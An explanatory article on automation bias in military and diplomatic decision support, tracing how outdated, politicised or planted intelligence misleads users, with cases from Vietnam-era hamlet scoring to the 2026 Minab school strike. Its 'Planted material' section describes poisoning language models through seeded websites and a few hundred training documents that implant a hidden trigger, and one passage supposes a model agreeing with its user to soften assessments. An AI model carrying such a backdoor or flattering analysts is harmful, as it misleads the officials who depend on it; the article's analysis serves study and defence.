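# Automation bias in military and diplomatic decision support when the intelligence is flawed

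## Automation bias and the systems that advise soldiers and diplomats

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants, even against contrary evidence. The idea comes from research on aircraft cockpits in the 1990s, and later studies found the same tendency among radiologists and car drivers. It now matters to armed forces and foreign ministries because both use software to sort intelligence, propose targets and draft assessments. Intelligence is difficult for such software to handle because some of it is old, some was planted by an opponent, and some was slanted by officials towards what their leaders hope to hear. The person who reads the output may trust it too much, or may reject good advice along with bad.

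### What a decision-support system does

A decision-support system (DSS) is software that analyses information and offers findings, rankings or recommendations to a person who makes the decision. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without human intervention once someone has activated it. Many decision-support systems contain no AI. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed and always produces the same answer from the same figures. Systems that use machine learning derive their rules from examples. For example, developers supply pictures labelled "missile", and the system classifies a new object by how closely it matches them.

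A headquarters looking for enemy armour receives satellite images, intercepted communications and map data separately. The decision support system first fuses them, for example by working out that a shape in an image and a radio signal from the same spot belong to one vehicle. Then it classifies the vehicle. In an example from *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a 2024 report commissioned by the International Committee of the Red Cross, a simple system might label the object an armoured fighting vehicle. A more advanced one might identify it with 85% confidence as an enemy battle tank that poses a threat, and recommend a strike with long-range artillery. The proposal joins a ranked list on an officer's screen. Target vetting, a check of the intelligence behind a proposed target, should come next, and a commander then approves or refuses the strike.

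The 85% is useful only if the system is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of a hundred vehicles given that label at that confidence, about 85 should turn out to be enemy tanks. The officer would also want to know the provenance of the data (where each piece came from, when, and through whose hands), but a one-line recommendation has little room for it. The ICRC also warns that when a system combines stages of analysis that people once worked on separately, its user may only be able to accept or reject the whole chain, and risks becoming what its report calls a human "rubber stamp".

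Several kinds of decision support systems are in use or on offer. Targeting platforms such as the American Maven Smart System combine computer vision with other data to identify targets, and US forces reportedly used Maven extensively in the 2026 war against Iran (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, *What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). Air-defence displays, such as those of the Patriot and Aegis systems, detect and label objects in the sky. Warning systems search incoming data for signs of an attack or a crisis. Assistants that run on large language models, which generate text from patterns in a vast body of writing, can summarise reports and draft assessments for an analyst or a diplomat.

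When Nadibaidze and colleagues surveyed the field in September 2024, most reported uses of AI in decisions about force concerned planning and conducting operations, and there were few public details about its use in strategy.

### Errors of commission and errors of omission

Airlines and regulators automated the cockpit largely to reduce human error. In the 1990s Kathleen Mosier, working at NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, asked whether the new devices produced errors of their own. In a 1998 paper, Mosier, Skitka and others described automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". That is, the pilot relies on the prompt on the screen instead of looking at the instruments.

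An error of commission is acting on wrong advice from a system. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) recounts the best-known example, a simulator study that Mosier and others published in 1992. During a simulated engine fire, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. Other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice, but 75% of the pilots using the automated checklist followed it, while 25% of those using a traditional checklist made the same mistake.

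An error of omission is failing to act or check because the system raised no alert, which the user takes to mean that nothing needs attention. For example, a pilot using autopilot may let the aircraft drift from its assigned altitude because no alarm sounds, even though the altimeter shows a different altitude from the flight plan. Similarly, an intelligence analyst may stop reading the raw reports on a border region because the warning system has issued no alerts.

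People also miss things without automated help, so the researchers needed a comparison group. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the programme, describes an experiment in which eighty students flew a simple simulated aircraft on a desktop computer, steering with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid could fail but the gauges would not. When the aid failed to announce six events, these students missed far more of them than the students without it did. They also followed most of its six wrong directives, even though their gauges contradicted them. Over all hundred events, though, the students with the aid gave more correct responses, about 89 on average against 84, so removing it would have eliminated the bias but lowered their overall score.

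### Complacency, trust and justified reliance

Operators are complacent when they stop monitoring a system because it usually works. Automation bias appears in the decision itself and can affect someone who is paying attention. Researchers disagree about how much this difference matters. Romeo and Conti (2025) use the two terms interchangeably in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies. Jovchevski and colleagues divide automation bias into two forms. In the weak form, which they think closely resembles complacency, the user never consults contrary evidence that is easily available. In the strong form, the user knows of the evidence and follows the system anyway.

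The distinction seems worth keeping for intelligence work because the two forms probably need different remedies. An analyst who did not check for conflicting reports may need more time, or a screen that shows the conflicting report beside the recommendation. Neither will help much if the analyst read the conflicting report and decided that the computer must be right.

Romeo and Conti follow the engineering researchers John Lee and Katrina See in defining trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal under uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behavior, and people can rely too much on a system they underrate. The students in Skitka's study guessed that the aid's directives were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they still followed most of the wrong ones. A questionnaire about trust in AI is therefore weak evidence of what an officer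 will do with a bad recommendation.

A person can follow wrong advice without being unreasonable. Jovchevski and colleagues count an error as automation bias only if contrary evidence was available. On their account, a pilot who obeys a faulty navigation instruction shows the bias if the instruments visibly contradict it, but not if nothing does, even if the aircraft ends up in the same wrong place either way.

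Some writers have cited Lavender, an Israeli system that produced lists of suspected combatants in Gaza, as a case of automation bias, because analysts reportedly approved names within seconds. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that if the analysts had no time to verify anything, the killings that resulted from errors were wrongful use of the system, and calling this "bias" puts the fault in the wrong place. Kahn and colleagues doubt the reports that approvals took only seconds, and attribute the way Lavender was used to the levels of confidence that commanders had accepted. The two accounts conflict on the facts, but both focus on decisions higher up rather than the analysts' psychology. Still, it is hard to separate bias from a lack of time to verify. Romeo and Conti list workload and time pressure among the conditions that make automation bias more likely, and at some point these conditions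 leave no room for judgement at all.

### The four outcomes of machine advice

Advice can be right or wrong, and its user can follow it or reject it.

| | User follows the advice | User rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Missed benefit; algorithm aversion, if this is the user's tendency |
| **Advice is wrong** | Error of commission or omission; automation bias, if contrary evidence was available | Correct override |

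Algorithm aversion is rejecting a system's advice when following it would give better results. Like over-reliance, it can kill people. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew had rejected a correct identification by the ship's combat system.

Bias is a pattern over many decisions, so a single case rarely proves either tendency. An officer who overrides a correct recommendation may have had a good reason at the time, and the table shows only the outcome. Anyone measuring bias has to count both kinds of error, because a unit that ignored its software altogether would show no automation bias but would lose the benefit of the software's correct recommendations. Training that consists only of warnings about AI could move people from accepting wrong recommendations to rejecting correct ones.

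### Why reliable systems make errors harder to catch

In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed experiments from health care and from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. A recurring result was that participants made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid whose accuracy stayed high than with one whose accuracy varied between high and low.

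People probably check a highly reliable aid less because they rarely find mistakes and learn that the effort is wasted. An aid that fails every so often gives them a reason to keep looking. The problem is worse when checking is difficult. Lyell and Coiera found automation bias even among people with a single task, typically a diagnosis, when verifying the answer was demanding. Confirming that a building on a target list is still used for the same purpose is similarly demanding.

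None of this makes accurate systems worse than erratic ones. The share of all decisions that go wrong because someone followed wrong advice is

(1 − accuracy of the advice) × (share of wrong advice that users follow).

Suppose, for illustration, that an aid is right 90% of the time and its users follow a third of its wrong advice. About 3 decisions in 100 go wrong. An improved version is right 99% of the time, and its users, now less watchful, follow four-fifths of its wrong advice. Even so, fewer than 1 in 100 go wrong. If the incoming intelligence then deteriorates until the improved version is right only 70% of the time, and its users behave as before, 24 decisions in 100 go wrong. The habits people formed while the data were good have become dangerous, possibly without any change on the screen to warn them.

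The finding rests on a comparison between steady high accuracy and fluctuating accuracy, so steadiness may account for much of the effect. Kahn and colleagues take it to mean that higher accuracy raises the likelihood of automation bias, and Romeo and Conti read it in a similar way. Lyell and Coiera also describe a fragmented literature in which few studies reported whether automation bias was statistically significant against a control condition. The direction of the effect is believable, but its size for a trained intelligence officer is unknown.

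### Degraded input

Degraded input is information that is already defective before the system processes it. The defects fall into five types, and one report can have several of them:

- Outdated information was correct once, such as the position of a unit that has since moved.
- Incomplete information leaves out something that would change the conclusion, often because no sensor or source covered it.
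- Unrepresentative information draws too heavily on some places, people or conditions, so that conclusions from it fail elsewhere.
- Politicised intelligence is intelligence whose collection, selection or wording someone has bent towards what leaders want or expect.
- Deliberately falsified information comes from someone who wants to mislead, through decoys, forged documents or false signals.

These defects can enter through a system's training data or through the live data it receives in use. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) points out that commanders struggle to obtain accurate data even on their own forces, that sensor coverage and deception skew the data they do have, and that combat data are scarce. Opponents also change their behaviour, which the ICRC expects to make training data obsolete quickly.

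A software fault is a different problem. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) cites the British Post Office, which wrongly prosecuted 736 of its branch managers for embezzlement using evidence from a faulty accounting system. The system could show a shortfall even when a manager's books were in order. Engineers can look for that kind of fault in the program and repair it.

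When the input is degraded, the software may have no fault to repair. In the earlier example of the formula for an aircraft's range, suppose an intelligence report puts the fuel load at 10 tonnes. The aircraft burns 2 tonnes an hour and flies at 800 kilometres an hour, so the formula gives a range of 4,000 kilometres. If the aircraft really carries 6 tonnes, its range is 2,400 kilometres. The software has worked as designed, so testers will find no defect in the formula, and a second program that uses the same report will give the same result. A check against independent data might expose the mistake, such as an account from a separate source at the airfield who saw how much fuel went in.

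Readers of politicised intelligence have the least reason to ask for such a check. The ICRC notes that people over-rely on machine output especially when it fits their expectations, and politicised intelligence is shaped to fit them. If a minister expects an attack and officials have been selecting reports that point to one, the system's assessment will look to the minister like confirmation from a neutral machine.

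## How intelligence becomes outdated, politicised or deceptive

Much of the damage to intelligence happens before any software handles it. Officials tell collectors what to look for, collectors choose what to report, and editors shorten the reports for senior readers. Any of them can leave out a doubt or favour a welcome answer without lying, and an opponent may have planted some of the material. During the Cold War, the United States fed information of this kind into computers to score hamlets in South Vietnam, and the Soviet Union did the same to score its own strength against America's.

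### From the source to the summary

Information can become outdated without anyone intending it, because nobody is responsible for checking old records. Old American target records reportedly contributed to the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. Judgements can also become outdated when analysts form a view early in a crisis and keep it after the evidence has changed. *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, quotes an earlier review that called this habit "perseveration".

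Requests for information also shape the reports that come back. Suppose ten embassies each watch for ten signs of an attack, such as staff working late at a defence ministry, and each sign appears by chance in one week out of ten. In an ordinary week, headquarters can expect ten alarms. If the embassies report only the alarms, headquarters never hears about the other ninety checks, which found nothing.

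Staff who write reports learn which answers please their superiors. The Foreign Service Journal (2024) published an account of this based on the experience of the American inspector general for reconstruction in Afghanistan. Many US staff were devoted to building Afghan institutions, but they "became experts at distortion", partly because their superiors held them accountable for quick progress that the country could not deliver.

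Summarising intelligence can make it misleading, even when every word comes from the original. Suppose an analyst thinks a claim is 80% likely if the source is honest and 20% likely if he is not, and gives his honesty an even chance. The claim is then 50% likely (half of 80 plus half of 20). An editor who keeps the 80% but cuts the remark about honesty makes a claim with an even chance of being true look like a confident finding.

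### The Hamlet Evaluation System

In January 1967 the US mission in South Vietnam began rating the country's hamlets every month, using the Hamlet Evaluation System (HES). American strategy depended on "pacification", which meant bringing rural people under the protection and authority of the South Vietnamese government, and the Secretary of Defense wanted a way to measure it. The American officer advising each district filled in a worksheet on every hamlet's military, political, economic and social conditions. Provincial staff reviewed the worksheets and sent them to Saigon for computer processing. Feichtinger (2022), in *Computing Counterinsurgency*, calls HES a new type of data-processing system and notes that it was highly controversial at the time.

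The obvious worry was that officers were assessing their own work. Each adviser helped run pacification in the district he scored, so a falling score could look like his failure. The person who reviewed his scores at province level also rated his performance.

The Army hired a contractor, the Simulmatics Corporation, to test whether this mattered. For *Hamlet Evaluation System Study*, Pool, Fowler and colleagues (1968) interviewed forty district advisers and sent Saigon University students to question villagers and hamlet chiefs. The researchers concluded that advisers were not inflating their ratings and that the system was a reasonably reliable guide to security trends. It was less reliable on development, and they advised against trusting some of the specific ratings for individual hamlets.

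Pool and colleagues' figures are less reassuring than their conclusion. They compared advisers' ratings with those of their own analysts in 28 districts. The two agreed in 20, the adviser's rating was higher in 7, and it was lower in 1. If mistakes were equally likely in either direction, chance would produce a split at least that lopsided about 7 times in 100. This suggests that advisers may have tended to rate districts too high, but the sample is small and the analysts' ratings were also opinions. Pool and colleagues said they could test only whether observers agreed, because nobody had a true measure of pacification to check the ratings against.

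The high ratings seem to have come from ignorance at least as much as ambition. Six of the 12 advisers with no training in Vietnamese rated their districts higher than the analysts did, compared with 1 of the 16 who had training. Advisers responsible for eighty or more hamlets also gave higher ratings than the analysts in three districts out of five, while the ratings matched in all nine districts that had a civilian adviser. An officer who cannot talk to villagers probably relies more on the district chief, a South Vietnamese official with his own reasons to report progress. Direct pressure seems to have been rare, since only two advisers out of forty said that a district chief had pressed them over a rating, and neither chief succeeded.

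Only one adviser said that he considered how his superior would receive the scores, and province staff denied using them to judge anyone. But the interviews were for an Army study, and few officers would admit in one to inflating their results. Pool and colleagues accepted that advisers might not be reporting declines. They expected the problem to grow if senior commanders took more interest in the scores, because advisers might interpret a request for accuracy as a request to show progress.

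In a later version of HES, a computer set the final score instead of the adviser. It combined the answers to 169 questions into a security rating between 1 and 5, then rounded the rating to a whole number before printing. A hamlet at 3.49 therefore appeared as a 3 and one at 3.51 as a 4. Declassified Air Force histories list hamlet security among the factors planners used to allocate weekly bombing missions, so a difference far too small for any adviser to observe may have affected which areas were bombed.

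The data had some value. *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam*, a later study based on HES records, found that killings of civilians varied with how much territory each side controlled, as existing theories of civil war predicted. Invented numbers would be unlikely to show that pattern. But people using the system in 1967 could not tell from the printout which ratings came from an officer who spoke the language and which came from one who had eighty hamlets and no interpreter he trusted.

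The pressure is easier to see in another dispute that year, over the number of enemy troops. The military command in Saigon had been telling the public that the enemy was losing troops faster than it could replace them, and the command wanted to leave part-time militia out of the count. CIA analysts thought the true total was much higher, but the agency gave way in September. In *Fixing the Facts* (2011), the political scientist Joshua Rovner concludes that the Johnson administration pressed the CIA to settle because it needed public support for the war.

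### RYAN and the score for Soviet power

Soviet leaders in the early 1980s feared a surprise nuclear attack. Memories of Hitler's 1941 invasion added to this fear, according to a CIA historical study (1997). The KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, ran a programme called RYAN or VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". It began in the 1970s as a computer model in Moscow and grew in 1981 into a worldwide search for signs that an attack was coming.

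The fullest public account of the model is the 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which the National Security Archive (2015), a Washington research group, published after seeking its release for 12 years. About 200 KGB employees fed data into the model, and the Soviet planning ministry contributed secret figures on the budget, labour force and currency reserves. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* quotes the Board's figure of over 40,000 weighted elements in the database. The model used these to calculate Soviet power as a percentage of American power, combining economic, military and political strength. The KGB reportedly sent the results each month to the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's top committee.

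| Score | What it meant |
|---|---|
| 100 | American power, a fixed value |
| 70 | A desirable margin for the Soviet Union |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The Soviet score by 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold |

If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military were to tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. A partly censored passage mentions a pre-emptive Soviet attack within a few weeks of that point. But the Board found no evidence that the Politburo planned anything based on the score, and thought it unclear how far the model influenced the Politburo's thinking. The Board suspected that a numerical model would have appealed to these leaders because almost all had trained as engineers.

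The score of 45 may have been accurate. The Soviet economy was in trouble, and the Board cites American simulations suggesting that after a surprise attack Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed. The weak point was the assumption KGB analysts used to interpret the score, that the United States might attack once it became strong enough. The model measured strength, using factors that Soviet experts considered decisive in the Second World War. More data of that kind could have made the score more precise but could not have shown whether anyone in Washington intended to attack.

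Evidence about intentions had to come from KGB officers abroad, and their superiors had already told them what the answer was. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, head of the KGB, told a conference of its officers that the Reagan administration was actively preparing for war. He gave a new institute until November to write the collection requirements, despite its pleas for more time, and some officers in the field thought the requirements were poorly conceived. One list included reports on movements of money and gold on Wall Street and on shipments of fine jewellery and rare paintings. Andropov also went to Prague to complain that Czechoslovak intelligence was showing too little enthusiasm.

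From February 1983, KGB stations in NATO countries had to report every two weeks, whether or not they had learned anything. This is good practice in principle, since headquarters needs to know when nothing is happening, but the London station sent alarming reports to satisfy the demand. According to the Board, none of the political officers who worked on RYAN there believed that an attack was close, and two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken. According to the CIA study, the KGB also abandoned proper tradecraft in this work and relied heavily on East German intelligence. Much of what outsiders know about the London station comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer there who was secretly working for Britain, so they know more about it than about any other station.

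Some of the fear came from an overestimate of missile range. The Pershing II missiles that NATO planned to base in West Germany had a range of 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow. Warsaw Pact sources put their range at 2,500 kilometres, which would have been enough to reach Moscow and cut the expected warning of an attack to about eight minutes.

The public record does not show whether the London reports ever entered the computer or changed its score, so RYAN is weak evidence that false reports corrupted a model. It is better evidence that leaders can receive a calculation and field reports that appear to support each other, even though both started from the leaders' own belief.

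The Board thought American analysts had made the opposite mistake. In May 1984 they wrote that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict. In June the officer responsible for warning sent the director of the CIA a memorandum listing evidence to the contrary, and the director forwarded it to the president. The August estimate repeated the May judgement in almost identical language. Analysts revised their view in 1988, but they put the revision in an annex to a closely held document not written for policymakers. The Board objected less to the analysts' original conclusion than to how they had explained away facts that did not fit it. Historians still disagree about whether that conclusion was right. Simon Miles argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack in 1983. If he is right, the 1984 estimates were more accurate than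 the Board allowed, though no better argued.

### Curveball and the Iraq estimate

People spread false intelligence about Iraq's alleged weapons without using a computer model. An Iraqi chemical engineer seeking asylum in Germany told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. The Germans passed almost a hundred reports from him to the American Defense Intelligence Agency, which code-named him Curveball. The agency circulated the reports without checking whether he was reliable, and American officers did not get to question him. In October 2002 US agencies stated with high confidence, in a National Intelligence Estimate (their most authoritative joint assessment), that Iraq had biological weapons. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, described the mobile laboratories to the UN Security Council in February 2003. After the invasion, inspectors found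 no such laboratories, and in 2011 Curveball admitted that he had made them up.

The WMD Commission, which President Bush appointed to examine the failure, reported in March 2005 that the claim about mobile production had rested almost entirely on Curveball. Some CIA officers had developed serious doubts about him before the war, but these doubts never reached Powell. The Defense Intelligence Agency had issued a notice in May 2002 that another source who described mobile laboratories was a fabricator, but it did not withdraw his earlier report, and analysts kept using it. The commission judged the president's daily briefings more alarmist and less nuanced than the estimate. Their repetition gave the impression of many corroborating reports when there were few sources.

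The public saw even less of the analysts' doubt. The unclassified version of the estimate, which the administration released in October 2002, omitted many phrases such as "we judge" along with details of which agencies dissented. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded in 2004 that readers of the public version would have thought the analysts were more certain than they were.

Whether political pressure caused the error is disputed. The WMD Commission found no evidence that anyone had pressured analysts to change their judgements, although it conceded that they had worked in an atmosphere that did not encourage scepticism. In *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures* (2006), the political scientist Robert Jervis also put most of the blame on analysis. He thought it reasonable to suspect that weapons existed, given Saddam Hussein's behaviour in the 1990s, but faulted the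 analysts for treating the suspicion as established and never testing the alternatives. He pointed out that intelligence services in countries that opposed the war held similar beliefs. The White House pushed hardest on the alleged link between Iraq and al-Qaeda, but the CIA mostly refused to endorse it.

In *Fixing the Facts*, Rovner argues that leaders are most likely to politicise intelligence when they have publicly committed themselves to a policy and face serious opposition at home, because the agencies' support then helps them to win the argument. Both conditions held in Washington and London in 2002. In his account, American and British estimates were cautious and full of gaps until that year, then became much more certain as the two governments prepared the public for war. There was too little new information to explain the change.

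Each side seems to explain a different part of the error. Jervis better explains why analysts believed in the weapons at all, since the belief was older than the campaign for war and extended well beyond the two governments running it. Rovner better explains why their confidence rose when it did. The commission tested whether analysts said that someone had pressed them to change a judgement. That test would miss an analyst who knew what the White House wanted and stopped asking awkward questions, perhaps without noticing.

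### The dismissals of 2025

In May 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US Director of National Intelligence, dismissed Mike Collins, acting chair of the National Intelligence Council, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Lillis, in *Gabbard fires two senior intelligence officials focused on assessing threats to US*, describes the council as the intelligence community's most senior analytical group. Its analysts had rebutted President Trump's claim that Venezuela's head of state was overseeing an "invasion" of the United States by the gang Tren de Aragua (Defense One, *US spy chief fires intelligence leaders who disputed Trump's Venezuela-gang claims*, 2025). *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials, changes who preps Trump's daily brief* (AP, 2025) reports that the dismissals came a week after the release of the analysts' declassified memorandum, which contradicted statements the administration had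 used to justify deporting Venezuelans.

Gabbard's office gave a different reason, telling AP that she had dismissed the two because they opposed Trump, though it offered no examples. It also said she was working to end the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence. Colorado Politics' *Gabbard purges 'Biden holdovers' on National Intelligence Council* (2025) reports that her officials also cited whistleblower complaints that Collins had been "deliberately undermining" the president's agenda. They said she would place the council within her own office to prevent politicisation. Lillis notes that critics believe the agencies are losing experienced staff because of Gabbard's campaign against politicisation and leaks.

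In August Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, dismissed Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, who led the Defense Intelligence Agency. In June the agency had produced a preliminary assessment that American strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months, while Trump maintained that they had obliterated it. Officials told reporters that Hegseth had lost confidence in Kruse but did not elaborate.

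The timing does not prove that the assessments caused the dismissals, and an official who really was slanting intelligence against a president would deserve to lose the job. The administration has not published evidence that would let outsiders judge. Whatever the true reason, the remaining analysts have seen senior colleagues lose their posts after contradicting the president, and some may soften later assessments. There is no public evidence yet that this has happened, and it would be hard to find because a softened assessment looks much like an honest one in a database. A language model that tends to agree with its user could soften the assessment further.

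### Planted material

Intelligence services have long fed each other false or selected material, but they cannot control how the recipient interprets it. The review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reports that, during the war scare, American agencies gave double agents material on US military plans to pass to the other side. The FBI noted that a reader could take some of it as a sign that the United States intended to strike first. In trying to deceive the other side, the agencies may have given RYAN's collectors just the evidence that Moscow had asked for.

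An opponent can now plant material for machines as well as for people. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites, republishes pro-Kremlin claims in dozens of languages. Few people visit the sites, so researchers suspect they are meant to be picked up by the software that gathers text for chatbots. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims from the network and reported in March 2025 that they repeated the claims in about a third of their answers.

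A second audit, *LLM grooming or data voids?* (2025) by Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues, found far less disinformation. Of the answers from four chatbots, 5% repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites. The references appeared mainly on narrow topics that reputable outlets had barely covered, and the chatbots often added that the claim was disputed. The researchers concluded that chatbots use these sites when they have little else to cite, and doubted that the network had manipulated the models themselves. The two audits used different questions, so neither audit's figures give a general rate. A lack of reliable sources would still put intelligence analysts at risk, because they often ask about small places and obscure armed groups, on which an opponent could supply most of the available text.

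Planted text can also enter a model's training data, which researchers call data poisoning. In October 2025, Alexandra Souly, Javier Rando and colleagues, from a group that included Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 documents were enough to implant a hidden behaviour in every model they tested, although the largest had trained on over twenty times as much data as the smallest. Many had assumed that the number of poisoned documents needed would grow in proportion to the training data. The implanted behaviour was harmless, as the models produced gibberish when they met a particular phrase, and the largest model had 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The results therefore do not show that 250 documents could make a leading model misjudge a country's intentions.

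In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Daniel Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of the models' training text with medical misinformation. The models became more likely to give harmful medical answers, yet they scored as well as clean models on standard tests of medical knowledge. A ministry that bought such a model because of its test scores would have had no sign that its training data had been corrupted.

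An opponent can probably plant a false report in the files a system reads more easily than corrupt its training, because the opponent does not have to guess which text a developer will collect. Curveball, for example, needed only one intelligence service to pass on his false story.

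## The Minab school strike of February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, and nobody corrected the American target record when the building became a school. As far as anyone knows, no Iranian had deceived the Americans about it.

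The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not released its report. The building's history is still well documented, because satellite images and archived copies of the school's website are public. Outsiders know much less about what happened inside US Central Command, the headquarters that carried out the attack, and most of what they know comes from anonymous officials. The fullest account, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, draws on Bloomberg's interviews with officials involved in the inquiry.

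### A base that became a school

Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base inside one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Work on the walls and entrances appears to have finished by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

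The school kept a connection to the IRGC. Some pupils were children of officers at the base and others came from local families, according to AP's reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). This connection did not make the school a lawful target. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, concludes that the building lost its status as a military target once it was physically separate from the base and in civilian use.

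The school was also easy to find online. A Reuters investigation, published in TimesLIVE as *Bombed Iranian girls school had vivid website and years long online presence* (2026), found dozens of photographs of the children and their activities, and an entry for the school in a local business listing.

At least one American analyst noticed the change and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, but the tool was not linked to the main database that planners use to develop targets. Staff reviewed the building several times after it was first listed, but nobody updated the database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

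Old data may not be the whole explanation. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, and the painted walls were already visible from space in 2018. If both dates are right, the planners could have seen a school in the imagery, and someone either misread it or never looked closely.

### MIDB and MARS

The main target database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which the Defense Intelligence Agency oversees. It dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people entering information by hand, so an entry can stay the same for years after the site it describes has changed. In Syria in the mid-2010s, American target data was sometimes 10 or 20 years old.

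The agency is replacing MIDB with the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), a more automated platform that uses AI, but the project is years behind schedule. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies. Straight Arrow News names both databases as sources of the old records on Iran, so MARS may already contain entries that nobody has rechecked.

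Even if MARS had been finished on time, the analyst's note might not have reached the target database, because at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to it.

Analysts were still working through the records on Iran when the war began. They had started with mobile and higher-threat sites, according to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), a summary of CNN's reporting. This order is understandable because a missile launcher can move overnight, but a building's use can also change, and much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes was more than ten years old.

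### How the school became a first-day target

In the last days of February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The IRGC's naval division was high on Central Command's list. Staff entered the Minab site, still classified as an IRGC facility, into the Maven Smart System with other potential targets, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

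Palantir's Maven combines more than 150 data inputs and helps staff plan strikes. Preparing lists of proposed targets used to take hours. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes, according to people involved in the inquiry. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

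According to the officials, people had found the building and classified it as military years earlier, and Maven recommended it as a target based on that classification. Maven included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a smaller role for Claude, scanning and summarising documents. Neither account connects Claude to the choice of the Minab building.

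A recommendation still has to pass several human checks. Reviewers normally recheck targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can request a computer vision comparison of old and new satellite images. The military experts Albergotti consulted did not know whether anyone had requested one for Minab. Lawyers also review targets, but Just Security points out that a legal review based on the old classification would not have exposed the mistake.

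Target vetting is optional under American doctrine. One former senior intelligence official found it unthinkable that a commander would skip it on the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone started the vetting process. This may be the most important gap in the public record. If vetting took place, the analysts responsible for testing the intelligence also missed the school, and the Pentagon needs to find out why. If it did not, the simplest remedy is to make vetting compulsory.

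The Pentagon also had specialists in preventing civilian deaths. The Biden administration had expanded this work after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, then cut the staff by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team shrank from ten members to one. Straight Arrow News reports that the command later refilled a few posts.

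Nobody from the civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site. Officials blamed the cuts and a separate decision to leave the team out of planning. The team's reviews had been routine in recent years but were never mandatory. It is unclear whether one would have raised doubts about the school, but it would probably have had a better chance of doing so than the legal review, because the team's work included looking beyond the target record to map a target's civilian surroundings.

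### The strike and the death toll

The missiles hit during morning lessons, when between 170 and 264 pupils were at the school. After the first strike, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and called their parents to collect them, and the second strike hit that room. According to the Los Angeles Times, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the building and its grounds, while Just Security counts three impacts on the compound. The counts may differ because American forces were also bombing the base next door. Satellite images show at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres.

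A stray missile is an unlikely explanation. Reuters found that the school and at least six buildings in the IRGC compound were the only places struck within five kilometres between 28 February and 2 March. People familiar with the strike told the Washington Post that the school building itself was on an American target list, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026).

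The death tolls vary:

| Origin of the count | Deaths | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg | More than 150, including at least 123 children | Los Angeles Times |
| Amnesty International | 156, including 120 children | Straight Arrow News |
| Iranian Red Crescent | 175 | TimesLIVE |
| Iranian state media | 168 children and 14 teachers | Aydogan |

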